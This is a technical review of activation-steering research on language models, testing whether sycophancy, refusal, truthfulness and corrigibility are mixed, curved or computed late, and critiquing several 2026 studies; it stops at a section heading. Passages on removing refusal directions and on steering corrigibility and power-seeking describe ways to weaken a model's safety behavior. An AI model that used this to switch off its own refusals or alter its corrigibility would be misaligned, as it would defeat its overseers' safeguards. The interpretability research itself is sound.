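Earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with a single vector, even if agreement and praise are separate behaviors. Vennemeyer and colleagues attribute this to overlap between a difference-of-means vector and each behavior in its examples. If the examples contain two behaviors in equal shares, and the directions for those behaviors are perpendicular, the vector's cosine similarity with each direction is 0.71. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test whether separate vectors would steer better than a pooled one.

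Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) did test this with a different split in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim, then gives in when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it starts neutral, then adopts the user's opinion. For each subtype and model, they collected 500 conversations in which the model gave in and 500 in which it did not, and balanced their average length. They tested each subtype's probe and steering vector on both subtypes. Probe scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

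| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Probe score, same subtype | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Probe score, other subtype | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.70 |
| Range of sycophancy rates, vector from same subtype | 63 to 82 points | 22 (factual), 59 (opinion) |
| Range of sycophancy rates, vector from other subtype | 63 to 82 points | 11 (factual), 19 (opinion) |

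Gemma seems to represent the two subtypes in much the same way, while Llama represents them largely separately. But a probe trained on both subtypes still scored 0.92 on each in Llama, so a dataset can mix behaviors even when a single direction separates its positive and negative examples well.

In Llama, Baez and colleagues compared a single vector made from both factual and opinion sycophancy with a separate vector for each, applied together at separately tuned strengths. For each method, they looked for the lowest sycophancy rate at which few enough answers fell outside both answer categories. For factual sycophancy, that rate was 11% with the pooled vector and 9% with the separate vectors. For opinion sycophancy, it was 14% and 7%. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because tuning two strengths allows many more settings than tuning one, including some close to the pooled vector.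 The halving for opinion sycophancy is encouraging, but the experiment covers only one behavior in one model.

The difference between the models also makes mixing less convincing as a general explanation. If the same behavior is mixed in Llama but not in Gemma, mixing should make a dataset hard to steer in some models but not in others. But Tan and colleagues found that datasets ranked similarly in steerability across four models.

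### Separate directions with the same effect

Studies of refusal show that finding several directions doesn't guarantee any benefit from using them separately. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. They computed each direction from 32 prompts of the relevant kind and 32 benign ones. In Gemma 2 9B, cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

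These cosines are less informative than they look, because ten of the eleven directions subtract an average taken over prompts from the same benign pool. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and the benign average were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would have a cosine of 0.5. So the typical values are about what we would expect if the kinds of refusal had nothing in common except differing from benign prompts.

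When Joad and colleagues steered along each direction, they got nearly the same result. The model refused more requests, both harmful and benign. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing context. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a similar result for two refusal directions about 75 degrees apart in the same model. Adding one of them at moderate strength changed the vocabulary of the refusals but not whether the model refused.

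Splitting the dataset therefore revealed structure in refusal but did not make refusal easier to steer. However, when Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction from the activations, the model still refused about 30 to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories. The categories rely on partly different components, even though adding any of the directions has much the same effect on whether the model refuses.

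### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Researchers can also look for groups without defining them in advance. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages. They clustered the positive and negative activations separately in selected attention heads, matched each negative cluster with a positive one, and used the differences between the matched clusters' averages as steering directions. They then steered each new input with the direction that best suited its activation.

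They tested six models on TruthfulQA and multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The better version of their clustering method raised this score by an average of 34.2% over no steering. Inference-Time Intervention, which adds a single difference-of-means direction in each selected head, raised it by 16.2%. Much of the average comes from Gemma 2 2B, where the score rose from 0.279 to 0.572. Without that model, the average gains are about 20% and 6%. The single direction slightly outperformed clustering in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In a test of four social traits in Llama 3 8B, the two versions of the clustering method improved on the unsteered model by 262% and 292%, compared with 269% for the single direction.

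Splitting therefore often helped, but the gain isn't good evidence that truthfulness consists of several behaviors. Wang and colleagues clustered the activations rather than the differences within pairs. Activations also contain the topic of the question, so the clusters may be topics. Their matching step also chooses directions that agree with one another as much as possible, which would be an odd way to separate unrelated behaviors. Results got worse when they chose the positive and negative clusters freely for each input, and worse again when they used the data to set the number of clusters. If the activations contained a few natural groups, the last change would probably have helped.

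*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) blends the shifts for several clusters according to the input, and also reports better control than with one vector. *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds clusters in the shifts themselves for a corrigibility behavior, though it obtains those shifts with a nonlinear method.

### Can better training data help?

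Braun concluded that better training data can't fix unreliable steering after comparing seven kinds of training prompt, all of which used the same questions. If a dataset mixed questions about money with questions about planning, adding instructions or worked examples would have left it just as mixed. The test questions would have been mixed too, so even a perfect vector for impatience about money would have failed on the questions about planning. Mixing would therefore produce the pattern Braun found, in which the same datasets steered badly under every prompt type. His results show that rewording the prompts doesn't help much, but not whether sorting the questions would.

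*Genesis Steering* (2026) chose the examples for its vectors by ranking them on how likely they were to have been in the model's training data. It built vectors from the 128 highest-ranked and 128 lowest-ranked examples on each side. In Tülu 3 8B, the top-ranked examples raised the steerability score by only 0.009 to 0.014 over random subsets of the same size. For the ranking with the largest gain, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.001 to 0.029. An example's likelihood of being in the training data has no obvious connection to which sub-behavior it shows, so the small gain is little evidence about whether separating the sub-behaviors would help.

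### A test for mixing

A proper test starts by dividing the questions into two halves, with the answer letters balanced in each. For every pair in the first half, one computes the activation difference at the steering layer and removes the letter direction. Without this removal, the clusters could reflect only the letter, as in the earlier example of four pairs, where the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) form two perfect clusters. One then scales each difference to length 1 so that the clusters depend on direction and not on length.

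K-means returns four clusters whenever k is set to four, even if the data has no distinct groups, so the clusters found in the first half need to be checked on the second half. One way is to cluster the second half independently and check whether the same directions appear. Another is to assign each held-out pair to the nearest cluster from the first half, then check whether the pair's difference has a higher cosine with that cluster's vector than with the pooled vector. Choosing the nearest cluster inflates the first cosine by chance. Repeating the whole procedure on artificial differences, drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, shows how large this inflation is.

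Each confirmed cluster then gets its own difference-of-means vector, built from the first half and rescaled to the length of the pooled vector. With 250 pairs and four clusters, each vector would come from about 60 pairs. If agreement within the cluster is 0.5, such a vector would have a cosine of about 0.98 with the vector from unlimited data, so small clusters need not be a problem. A vector from a random subset of the same size is a fair control.

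The last step is to steer every cluster of held-out questions with every cluster's vector. The known positive and negative answers to a test question determine its cluster, but the model sees only the question. If there are $K$ equally common sub-behaviors with directions at right angles, a cluster's own vector should have $\sqrt{K}$ times the slope of the pooled vector, or twice the slope for four clusters. Each vector should have little effect on other clusters, or a negative effect if the sub-behaviors are opposed. Most anti-steerable inputs should become steerable with their own cluster's vector. Baez and colleagues' results for Llama partly fit this pattern, since each vector worked better on its own subtype than on the other.

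Several results would count against mixing:

- The clusters do not reappear in the second half, or fit it no better than clusters found in the artificial data.
- Every cluster's vector works about equally well on every cluster, as with refusal. The clusters may then be real, but they don't explain why steering fails.
- A cluster's own vector steers it no better than the pooled vector or one from a random subset.
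- About as many inputs remain anti-steerable within each cluster as in the whole dataset.

A failed clustering test is weaker evidence if most of each difference is specific to the pair, because k-means may then miss real groups. Sorting the questions by hand, for example into those about money and those about planning, avoids this problem and produces groups that are easier to interpret. But it can only test divisions that someone thinks of, so it makes sense to try both methods.

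If the dataset mixes four behaviors, steering should improve as the number of clusters rises to four, then level off. In Llama 2 7B, Wang and colleagues' method did best with five or six clusters, at the top of the range they tried. If steering kept improving as the clusters got smaller, that would suggest that the right direction changes gradually from one input to the next.

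## Testing for concepts that are curved or spread over several directions

When one vector steers a behavior badly, researchers often conclude that the model represents the behavior nonlinearly. Braun reaches this conclusion about his least steerable datasets, although he tested no nonlinear method. "Nonlinear" can mean that a behavior depends on several fixed directions, lies on a curve, or has a straight direction that differs between contexts. In the table, $t$ is how much of the concept an input contains and $c$ is the context.

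| Case | What the concept adds to the activation | When one added vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several fixed directions | $t_1u_1 + t_2u_2 + \dots$ | When the vector leaves out a direction that matters |
| Curve | $\gamma(t)$ | When the input starts far from where the vector came from |
| Context-dependent direction | $t\,u(c)$ | When $u(c)$ points somewhere else in the new context |

A representation that uses several fixed directions is still linear in the mathematical sense, because adding $u_1 + u_2$ pushes along both at once. But it makes a behavior harder to suppress than to promote. If either direction alone can trigger the behavior, pushing along one is enough to produce it, but after suppressing one, the other can still trigger it. Steering would then work better at positive strengths than at negative ones.

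### What a circle does to a steering vector

The days of the week are the standard example of a curved concept. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each following day 51.4 degrees further around. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday. The vector that moves Monday forward one day therefore moves Friday back one day.

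Averaging over more pairs makes this worse. If $p_j$ is the position of day $j$, the difference-of-means vector for "one day later" is

$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7}(p_{j+1} - p_j) = 0$$

because every day appears once as the positive example and once as the negative one.

A single vector can still steer towards a fixed day on the circle. The average for Tuesday minus the average for the other six days points from the center towards Tuesday. Adding this vector at a strength of 2 makes Tuesday the nearest day for all seven starting points, although they end up 1.5 to 3.3 times the circle's radius from the center. Most steering targets are more like "Tuesday" than "one day later", since the experimenter wants a particular kind of answer wherever the model starts. For these targets, the main danger is that the vector pushes activations off the curve and into regions that later layers handle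 badly.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week at layer 28. They replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two days, either along the curve or along a straight line. Probability passed through the days in order along the curve but jumped between non-neighboring days along the straight line. They saw similar jumps for months, letters and ages, and near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single correct candidate. Both paths had the same endpoints, so the straight line did worse only between them, at partial steering strengths.

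Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the points between the days represent anything in the model. When they steered around the circle at layer 2 of the same model, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, which they attribute to that layer being close to the output. They also looked for concepts that might lie between the days. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering partway towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event. The days therefore seem to be seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

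Such plateaus could explain some steering failures without a curve. If a behavior also has a few separate states, a small push will do nothing and a slightly larger one will change the answer, even if the behavior lies on a straight line. In that case, a low slope at small steering strengths is not evidence of a curve.

Weekdays also show that a concept can be curved without depending on context. Gupta and colleagues took short excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the excerpt moved all seven activations together but did not rotate them around the circle. Adding the vector from one day to another should therefore turn the first day into the second in most contexts, even though no single vector shifts every day to the next.

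### Measuring curvature in behavior datasets

*Curveball Steering* provides the most direct attempt to measure curvature for behaviors of the kind in Tan and colleagues' datasets. The researchers tested four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility. For each one, they trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a short code $z$ and then reconstruct the activation from it. They drew 500 random pairs of activations and computed

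$$R = \frac{d_{\mathrm{geo}}(z_1, z_2)}{\|z_1 - z_2\|}$$

The numerator is the length of the shortest path between the two codes, where the length of each step depends mainly on how far the reconstructed activation moves. The denominator is the straight-line distance between the codes. Many pairs had ratios well above 1, and the ratios differed systematically between concepts. The researchers plot the distributions but don't give averages. They conclude that the activation spaces are not flat.

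The ratio $R$ does not support this conclusion, because its two distances have different units. If the decoder multiplied every code by 5, the space would be flat, but $R$ would be 5 for every pair. Training pulls the codes towards a standard size whatever the size of the activations, so a concept with widely scattered activations can have a high ratio without any curvature. The path length also grows where the autoencoders disagree, which tends to happen where there is little data.

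Dividing the length of the path between the two reconstructed activations by the straight-line distance between them would cancel the units. The ratio would be exactly 1 in a flat space. On a circle, it would be only 1.03 for neighboring weekdays and only 1.57 even for opposite points.

### How Curveball steering works

Curveball steering uses kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. Kernel PCA with a polynomial kernel does the same after adding products of the activation's coordinates, such as $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$, as extra coordinates. It uses the kernel $k(x, y) = (x \cdot y + \gamma)^p$, where $p$ is 2 or 3, to avoid computing all the products. A straight line in the enlarged space can correspond to a curve in the original one.

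The method has five steps:

1. Fit the mapping $\phi$ to the training activations and keep the 20 components that vary most.
2. Map the positive and negative examples, subtract the average of the negatives from the average of the positives, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $\hat z$.
3. At each generated token, map the current activation $a$ to $\phi(a)$ and add $\alpha \hat z$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength.
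4. Map the result back to activation space with $\psi$, an approximate inverse estimated from the training activations.
5. Add back the part of $a$ that the mapping lost, $a - \psi(\phi(a))$.

The steered activation is therefore

$$a' = a + \big[\psi(\phi(a) + \alpha \hat z) - \psi(\phi(a))\big]$$

The term in brackets replaces the $\lambda s$ of CAA. If $\phi$ and $\psi$ are both linear, the term is the same for every input. Otherwise, its direction and length both depend on $a$.

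The researchers first tested Curveball on artificial data with adjustable curvature. They placed two classes of points on separate patches of a sphere with radius $10/\kappa$ and projected them into 512 dimensions. They varied the curvature $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength from 0 to 20, then measured how close the steered points came to the average of the target class and how far they ended up from the training data. Below a curvature of 2, Curveball and linear steering performed similarly. Above about 8, linear steering broke down, and above 10 its points ended up about three times as far from the training data as Curveball's. In 72.9% of the conditions, Curveball came about as close to the target average as linear steering did, or closer.

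This test changes the sphere's size along with its curvature, so it can't separate their effects. As $\kappa$ rises from 0.1 to 20, the sphere's radius shrinks from 100 to 0.5, while the range of strengths stays the same. The same linear push becomes 200 times larger relative to the sphere, so it would overshoot even if the surface were flat. Curveball's inverse mapping in this test also returned a weighted average of training points, which keeps its output near the data at almost any strength. A fairer test would bend the surface while keeping the distance between the classes fixed, and tune the strength separately for each method.

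### Gains on two language models

The researchers then compared Curveball with a linear difference-of-means vector in Llama 3.2 1B (at layer 10) and Phi-3.5-mini (at layer 22). For the first four concepts, the table shows the increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For the last four, it shows the increase in a judge's score for open-ended answers, out of 100. The lead is Curveball's increase minus the linear vector's.

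| Concept | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball | Llama, lead | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | +31 | 2.9 | 14.9 | +12 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | +13 | 2.3 | 6.7 | +4.4 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | +10 | 0.6 | 25.4 | +24.8 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | −4 | 2.1 | 93.4 | +91.3 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | +4.1 | 85 | 100 | +15 |
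| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | −3.5 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Humor | 54.9 | 28.2 | −26.7 | 85 | 75 | −10 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | −59.6 | 61 | 100 | +39 |

Curveball did better than the linear vector in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight open-ended ones. In Llama, the linear vector raised the four trait scores by 49 points on average, and Curveball raised them by 28.

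If curvature explains why some behaviors steer badly, Curveball should help most where the linear vector does worst. All four traits tested in Llama fit this prediction. The smaller the linear vector's gain, the better Curveball does by comparison. But Curveball's gains vary much less across these traits than the linear gains do, so subtracting the linear gains from Curveball's produces this pattern almost automatically. The multiple-choice results don't show the pattern. In Llama, the linear vector did about equally well on self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, but Curveball's lead ranged from 10 to 31 points. In Phi, the linear vector moved all four behaviors by less than 3 points, while Curveball's lead ranged from 4 to 91.

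Phi's results may reflect the question format more than curvature. Linear vectors raised the model's trait scores by 61 to 90 points, so a problem shared by the multiple-choice questions seems more likely than four behaviors that are each curved. The average gain of 93.4 points on corrigibility is also odd, because it is possible only if Phi gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 6.6% or less without steering. Perhaps the unsteered model rarely began its answer with either letter, and steering mainly made it answer in the expected format. The logit difference between the two letters would show whether this happened.

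The two methods also received unequal tuning. For each combination of model, concept and layer, the researchers searched over kernel types and settings, including 63 polynomial versions, and kept the one that reconstructed the activations best. The linear baseline's only setting was its strength. The search did not select on steering success, so this is less unfair than picking the best of 63 steering results. Still, the comparison lacks the obvious control of setting $p = 1$ in the same procedure. This gives linear steering within 20 components, which would show how much of the gain comes from the procedure and how much from the curve.

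Curveball's gain may also come from the length of its push. In Llama, it tended to push harder on examples whose positive and negative activations were further apart. The rank correlation between push length and this distance was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, the three multiple-choice behaviors on which Curveball outperformed the linear vector. For corrigibility, on which it did worse, the correlation was −0.42. The researchers suggest using this correlation to predict when Curveball will help, but it could also mean that Curveball does better because it adjusts the strength of the push to each input. Steering in the linear direction with Curveball's push length on each input would test whether the gain comes from the length or the direction.

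### Clusters in the corrigibility data

To explain why Curveball works, the researchers looked at corrigibility in Llama. They clustered the negative activations and computed a separate vector from each cluster to its matching positive examples. These vectors formed distinct groups far from the overall vector, and Curveball's own shifts also fell into separate groups of directions. The other concepts showed similar patterns. The researchers conclude that a single vector has to compromise between regions that need different directions. However, corrigibility in Llama was the only multiple-choice case in which Curveball did worse than the linear vector, so the clusters can't explain a success there.

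If the directions form separate clusters, a mix of behaviors in the dataset explains them at least as well as a curved concept does. If the data covered a smooth curve evenly, the directions would fan out gradually, without gaps. Gaps would appear if the data occupied only a few points on the curve, like the seven weekdays, or if the dataset combined several behaviors.

The answer letter could also produce these clusters, as in the earlier example of four pairs. The researchers shuffled the options, so some negative examples would end on A and others on B. The multiple-choice behaviors also showed clearer clusters than the open-ended traits, as we would expect if the letters caused them.

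The letter could explain part of Curveball's advantage. Let $\ell$ be 1 if an example ends on B and −1 if it ends on A, and let $c$ be 1 if (B) is the corrigible option and −1 if (A) is. With balanced letters, $\ell$ and $c$ each have the same average among the positive and negative examples, so the difference-of-means vector contains neither. But their product $\ell c$ is 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. A polynomial kernel's coordinates include such products. If the 20 components retain this one, Curveball can push towards B when (B) is corrigible and towards A when (A) is, which no single added vector can do directly.

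This would be a context-dependent direction, since it is straight for each order of the options and reverses when they swap places. It would raise multiple-choice scores without making the model more corrigible in conversation. Llama's results fit this explanation, because Curveball's advantage on that model was mostly limited to multiple choice. Phi's results fit less well, since Curveball also did better on rudeness and sadness. Steering the same four behaviors in open-ended answers would test the explanation.

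### Several directions for refusal

Refusal provides the best evidence that a model can have several directions for one behavior. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions affect refusal. Such a cone contains every combination $\sum_i \lambda_i b_i$ of perpendicular vectors $b_i$ with nonnegative weights $\lambda_i$.

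A five-dimensional cone could come from a single mechanism. Suppose only one direction, $g$, affects refusal. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $g$, and every combination of them with non-negative weights then has a cosine of at least 0.45. Adding any vector in the cone would push the model towards refusal. With $n$ dimensions the minimum cosine is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the weakest directions should lie at the cone's edges and get weaker as the cone gains dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues observed both. But much of their evidence comes from removing directions, and this arithmetic does not directly apply to removal.

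Their second experiment is better evidence of separate mechanisms. They found that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because changing one can alter how strongly later layers express the other. They therefore searched for directions that leave each other's expression almost unchanged throughout the model. They found several that still affected refusal, and in Gemma 2 2B the effects partly added up.

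Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one that the model should refuse for each reason, and an answerable version of each. In three chat models and a retrained version of each, the highest cosine similarity between the two refusal directions at any layer was 0.70 to 0.79. The parts specific to each kind of refusal became more prominent in the upper layers.

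These cosines are more convincing than the ones Joad and colleagues found, which could largely come from subtracting a shared benign average. Son and colleagues subtracted a separate set of matched prompts for each kind of refusal, so two unrelated kinds should have a cosine near zero. But the kinds were not interchangeable. A classifier trained on safety refusals identified 80 to 86% of the knowledge examples correctly, while one trained on knowledge refusals was correct on only 58 to 63% of the safety examples.

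Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components from a large learned set, to examine why different directions steer so similarly. They found a small core of components common to the categories and a long tail specific to particular topics or styles of refusal. Vectors built from the components most associated with each category also made the model refuse more, while vectors built from random components had much weaker effects. Part of the similarity in steering is a ceiling effect, because at the strengths in their main comparison, nearly every direction made Gemma 2 9B refuse more than 90% of both harmful and benign prompts.

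Refusal therefore has several directions, yet one vector steers it well. More generally, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the number of dimensions a behavior occupies only weakly predicts how well it can be steered. Having several directions makes single-vector steering fail only if the vector misses the directions that affect the behavior being measured.

### Classifiers and the number of dimensions

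A linear classifier could show whether an unsteerable behavior has a usable straight direction. Braun trained logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis classifiers on the 500 positive and 500 negative activations in each dataset. In the least steerable datasets, the two groups overlapped heavily along the steering vector but hardly at all along the directions the classifiers found. This seems to suggest that the model represents these behaviors linearly and that the difference of means gives the wrong direction.

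But Braun measured the separation on the same activations that he used to train the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so a classifier that assigns the label $y_i$ to activation $a_i$ has to satisfy

$$w \cdot a_i = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 1000$$

These are 1,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Unless some activations are exact linear combinations of others, a solution exists for any labels, even ones assigned by coin flips. Good separation on the training data is therefore no evidence that the model represents the behavior linearly. The less steerable datasets did have a smaller gap between the groups, but the size of the gap depends on the classifier's settings and the spread of the activations as well as on the behavior.

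The classifier's accuracy on new questions would be informative. Both halves of a pair should go into the same part of the split, so that the classifier never trains on a test question. Repeating the procedure after swapping the labels in randomly chosen pairs shows what accuracy to expect by chance. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, a linear classifier distinguished refusals of harmful requests from self-reference refusals with perfect accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, which tests each example with a classifier that did not train on it.

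If a linear classifier had high held-out accuracy on an unsteerable behavior, that would be evidence against the idea that steering failed because the concept is curved or its direction depends on context. The cause would instead be the choice of vector or what later layers do with it. If a linear classifier did no better than chance but a quadratic one did well, the model would represent the behavior only through combinations of features, such as $\ell c$ in the example with answer letters.

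### A fair comparison of methods

A proper test needs both behaviors that are easy to steer and behaviors that are hard to steer, chosen from the results of an earlier experiment. If the hard ones were chosen because the linear vector did badly on them in the same experiment, the comparison would favor every other method, since some of those failures would be due to chance. About six behaviors from each end of Tan and colleagues' ranking would be enough.

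Each behavior then gets five treatments:

- one difference-of-means vector
- several vectors added together
- several vectors, with a rule that chooses one for each input from the question alone
- a curved method such as Curveball
- the single vector with the curved method's length on each input

Every method, whether curved or a single vector, should get the same number of trials to tune its layer, strength and method-specific settings on the same validation questions. Comparing the methods at the same average push size prevents one from winning just because it pushes harder. The final scores should come from open-ended prompts and new multiple-choice questions, each asked with the answer options in both orders. Behavior and coherence should be scored separately.

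The most important measurement is how much more a method helps on hard-to-steer behaviors than on easy ones. If steering along a curve improves both equally, it is a better way to steer, but it doesn't explain why some behaviors are harder to steer than others.

| Result on the hard behaviors | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The single vector catches up after equal tuning | The original settings were poor |
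| Several vectors added together beat one, and choosing between them for each input adds nothing | Several fixed directions |
| The curved method wins, and choosing from a larger set of vectors keeps closing the gap | A curve, or a direction that changes gradually with context |
| One vector works well within each topic or option order but not across them | A context-dependent direction |
| The single vector does as well as the curved method once it copies that method's lengths | Inputs need different strengths |

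A mixed dataset could also produce the fourth result if its sub-behaviors match the topics, so a researcher who gets that result should also run the clustering tests.

Distinguishing a curved concept from one whose direction changes gradually with context requires examples at several levels of the behavior, because two levels give only one difference to measure. An experimenter could write answers on the same topic that range from firmly resisting a change of goals to welcoming it, and compute the vector from each level to the next. These vectors would all point the same way if the levels lay on a straight line, and would turn steadily if they lay on a curve. On the weekday circle, for example, the cosine between two such vectors is 0.62 for neighboring steps and −0.90 for steps three days apart. If the vectors point the same way within a topic but change when the same levels appear in another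 topic, the direction depends on context.

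## Testing for behaviors computed late or by many components

A behavior can have a single direction that is the same in every context and still resist steering if the layers after the steered one make little use of that direction. Those layers may take their information from elsewhere in the residual stream. They may compute the behavior only in deeper layers, from inputs the vector doesn't change, or they may respond to the vector by writing something close to its opposite. In each case, a probe could still read the behavior almost perfectly at the steered layer.

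### Readable directions and usable ones

Suppose two numbers in the residual stream both correlate with the behavior, each averaging 1 in the positive examples and −1 in the negative ones. The first has a variance of 0.01 within each group and the second has a variance of 1, but later layers use only the second. A linear classifier weights each number by the gap between the groups divided by the variance, which gives the direction (100, 1). The difference of means is (2, 2). The classifier's direction is better for detecting the behavior but nearly useless for changing it, because a push of length 1 along it changes the second number by only 0.01. An equally long push along the difference of means changes that number by 0.71.

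Several studies suggest that steering along a probe direction often has little effect, even when the probe is accurate. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on eight public training snapshots of each of six Pythia models, which range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The probes predicted the target variable almost perfectly from the first snapshot onward. Steering along the probe direction had no more effect than steering along a random one in 43 of the 48 snapshots. It made answers worse in four and better in one.

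In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the activations of Gemma 2 9B into features with a sparse autoencoder. The features most aligned with a truth probe overlapped by only about 12% with the features that drove the model's output. Removing features in both groups flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features aligned only with the probe. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering on individual medical questions.

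Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small push $v$ into three factors. Let $P$ be the total probability of the words that express a concept. Then

$$\Delta P \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

Here $Jv$ is the change that the push causes in the logits, and $r$ is a list with 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for every other token. The standard deviations and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the logits. The second, responsiveness, equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, so it is close to zero when the model almost never or almost always uses the concept's words. The third, alignment, measures whether the push raises the logits of those words relative to others.

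Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At a typical activation, the later layers were sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Difference-of-means vectors had 90% more capacity than random directions, while probe vectors had 38% more. When they restricted the probes to the sensitive directions, the median steering effect rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, and the probes lost only 3% of their accuracy. This is good evidence that unused directions weaken steering, because the concepts and models stayed the same. But it explains the failures of probe vectors better than those of CAA, whose difference-of-means vectors have less of this problem.

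The best-aligned direction also varied between contexts, and a poorly aligned vector could lower the concept's probability. That would make an input anti-steerable.

### Reading the output from a middle layer

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to earlier layers as well as the last. Billa uses the lens to predict where steering will work. For $N$ prompts, each with a correct next token $t_i$, the measure at layer $\ell$ is

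$$A_{\mathrm{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\Big]$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$, or lens accuracy, is the share of prompts on which the correct token gets the highest score. Computing it requires no training.

Billa first used five families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word forms, and analogies. For each family, he picked one answer as the target, such as "Spanish" in geography. He computed the steering vector by subtracting the mean activation on the other prompts from the mean activation on prompts with that answer. He then added the vector to the model's activations on the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose.

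In Gemma 2 2B, lens accuracy was zero in all five families up to layer 15 of 26 and rose sharply in the last third of the model. Steering followed the same pattern. In one demonstration, a vector for Paris over London had no effect at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris". Across layers, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and the steering effect was 0.72 to 0.87 within each family. Part of this correlation comes from depth, since both rise towards the output, but the partial correlation controlling for layer number was still 0.51.

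To compare concepts, Billa wrote 25 more uniform families. Each uses consistent templates and has two possible answers, such as "metal" and "wood", with about the same number of prompts for each answer. He then correlated each family's highest lens accuracy at any layer with its largest steering effect. The number of families is in brackets.

| Model | All controlled families | Families with lens accuracy above 0.1 |
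|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

The first column of results includes many families that have lens accuracy near zero and that steering hardly moved. In Gemma, these are half the families, so the correlation of 0.86 largely reflects the gap between them and the rest. The data can't show whether the weaker correlations above this floor are a feature of smaller models, as Billa describes them. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the smallest of the five models, has the highest correlation, and with 12 families, a correlation of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.85.

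When Billa compared families without controlling their format, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. He attributes this to differences in the number of possible answers, the group sizes and the prompts. The explanation is plausible, but it limits the measure's use, because someone comparing sycophancy with refusal cannot put both in the same template.

### What lens accuracy measures

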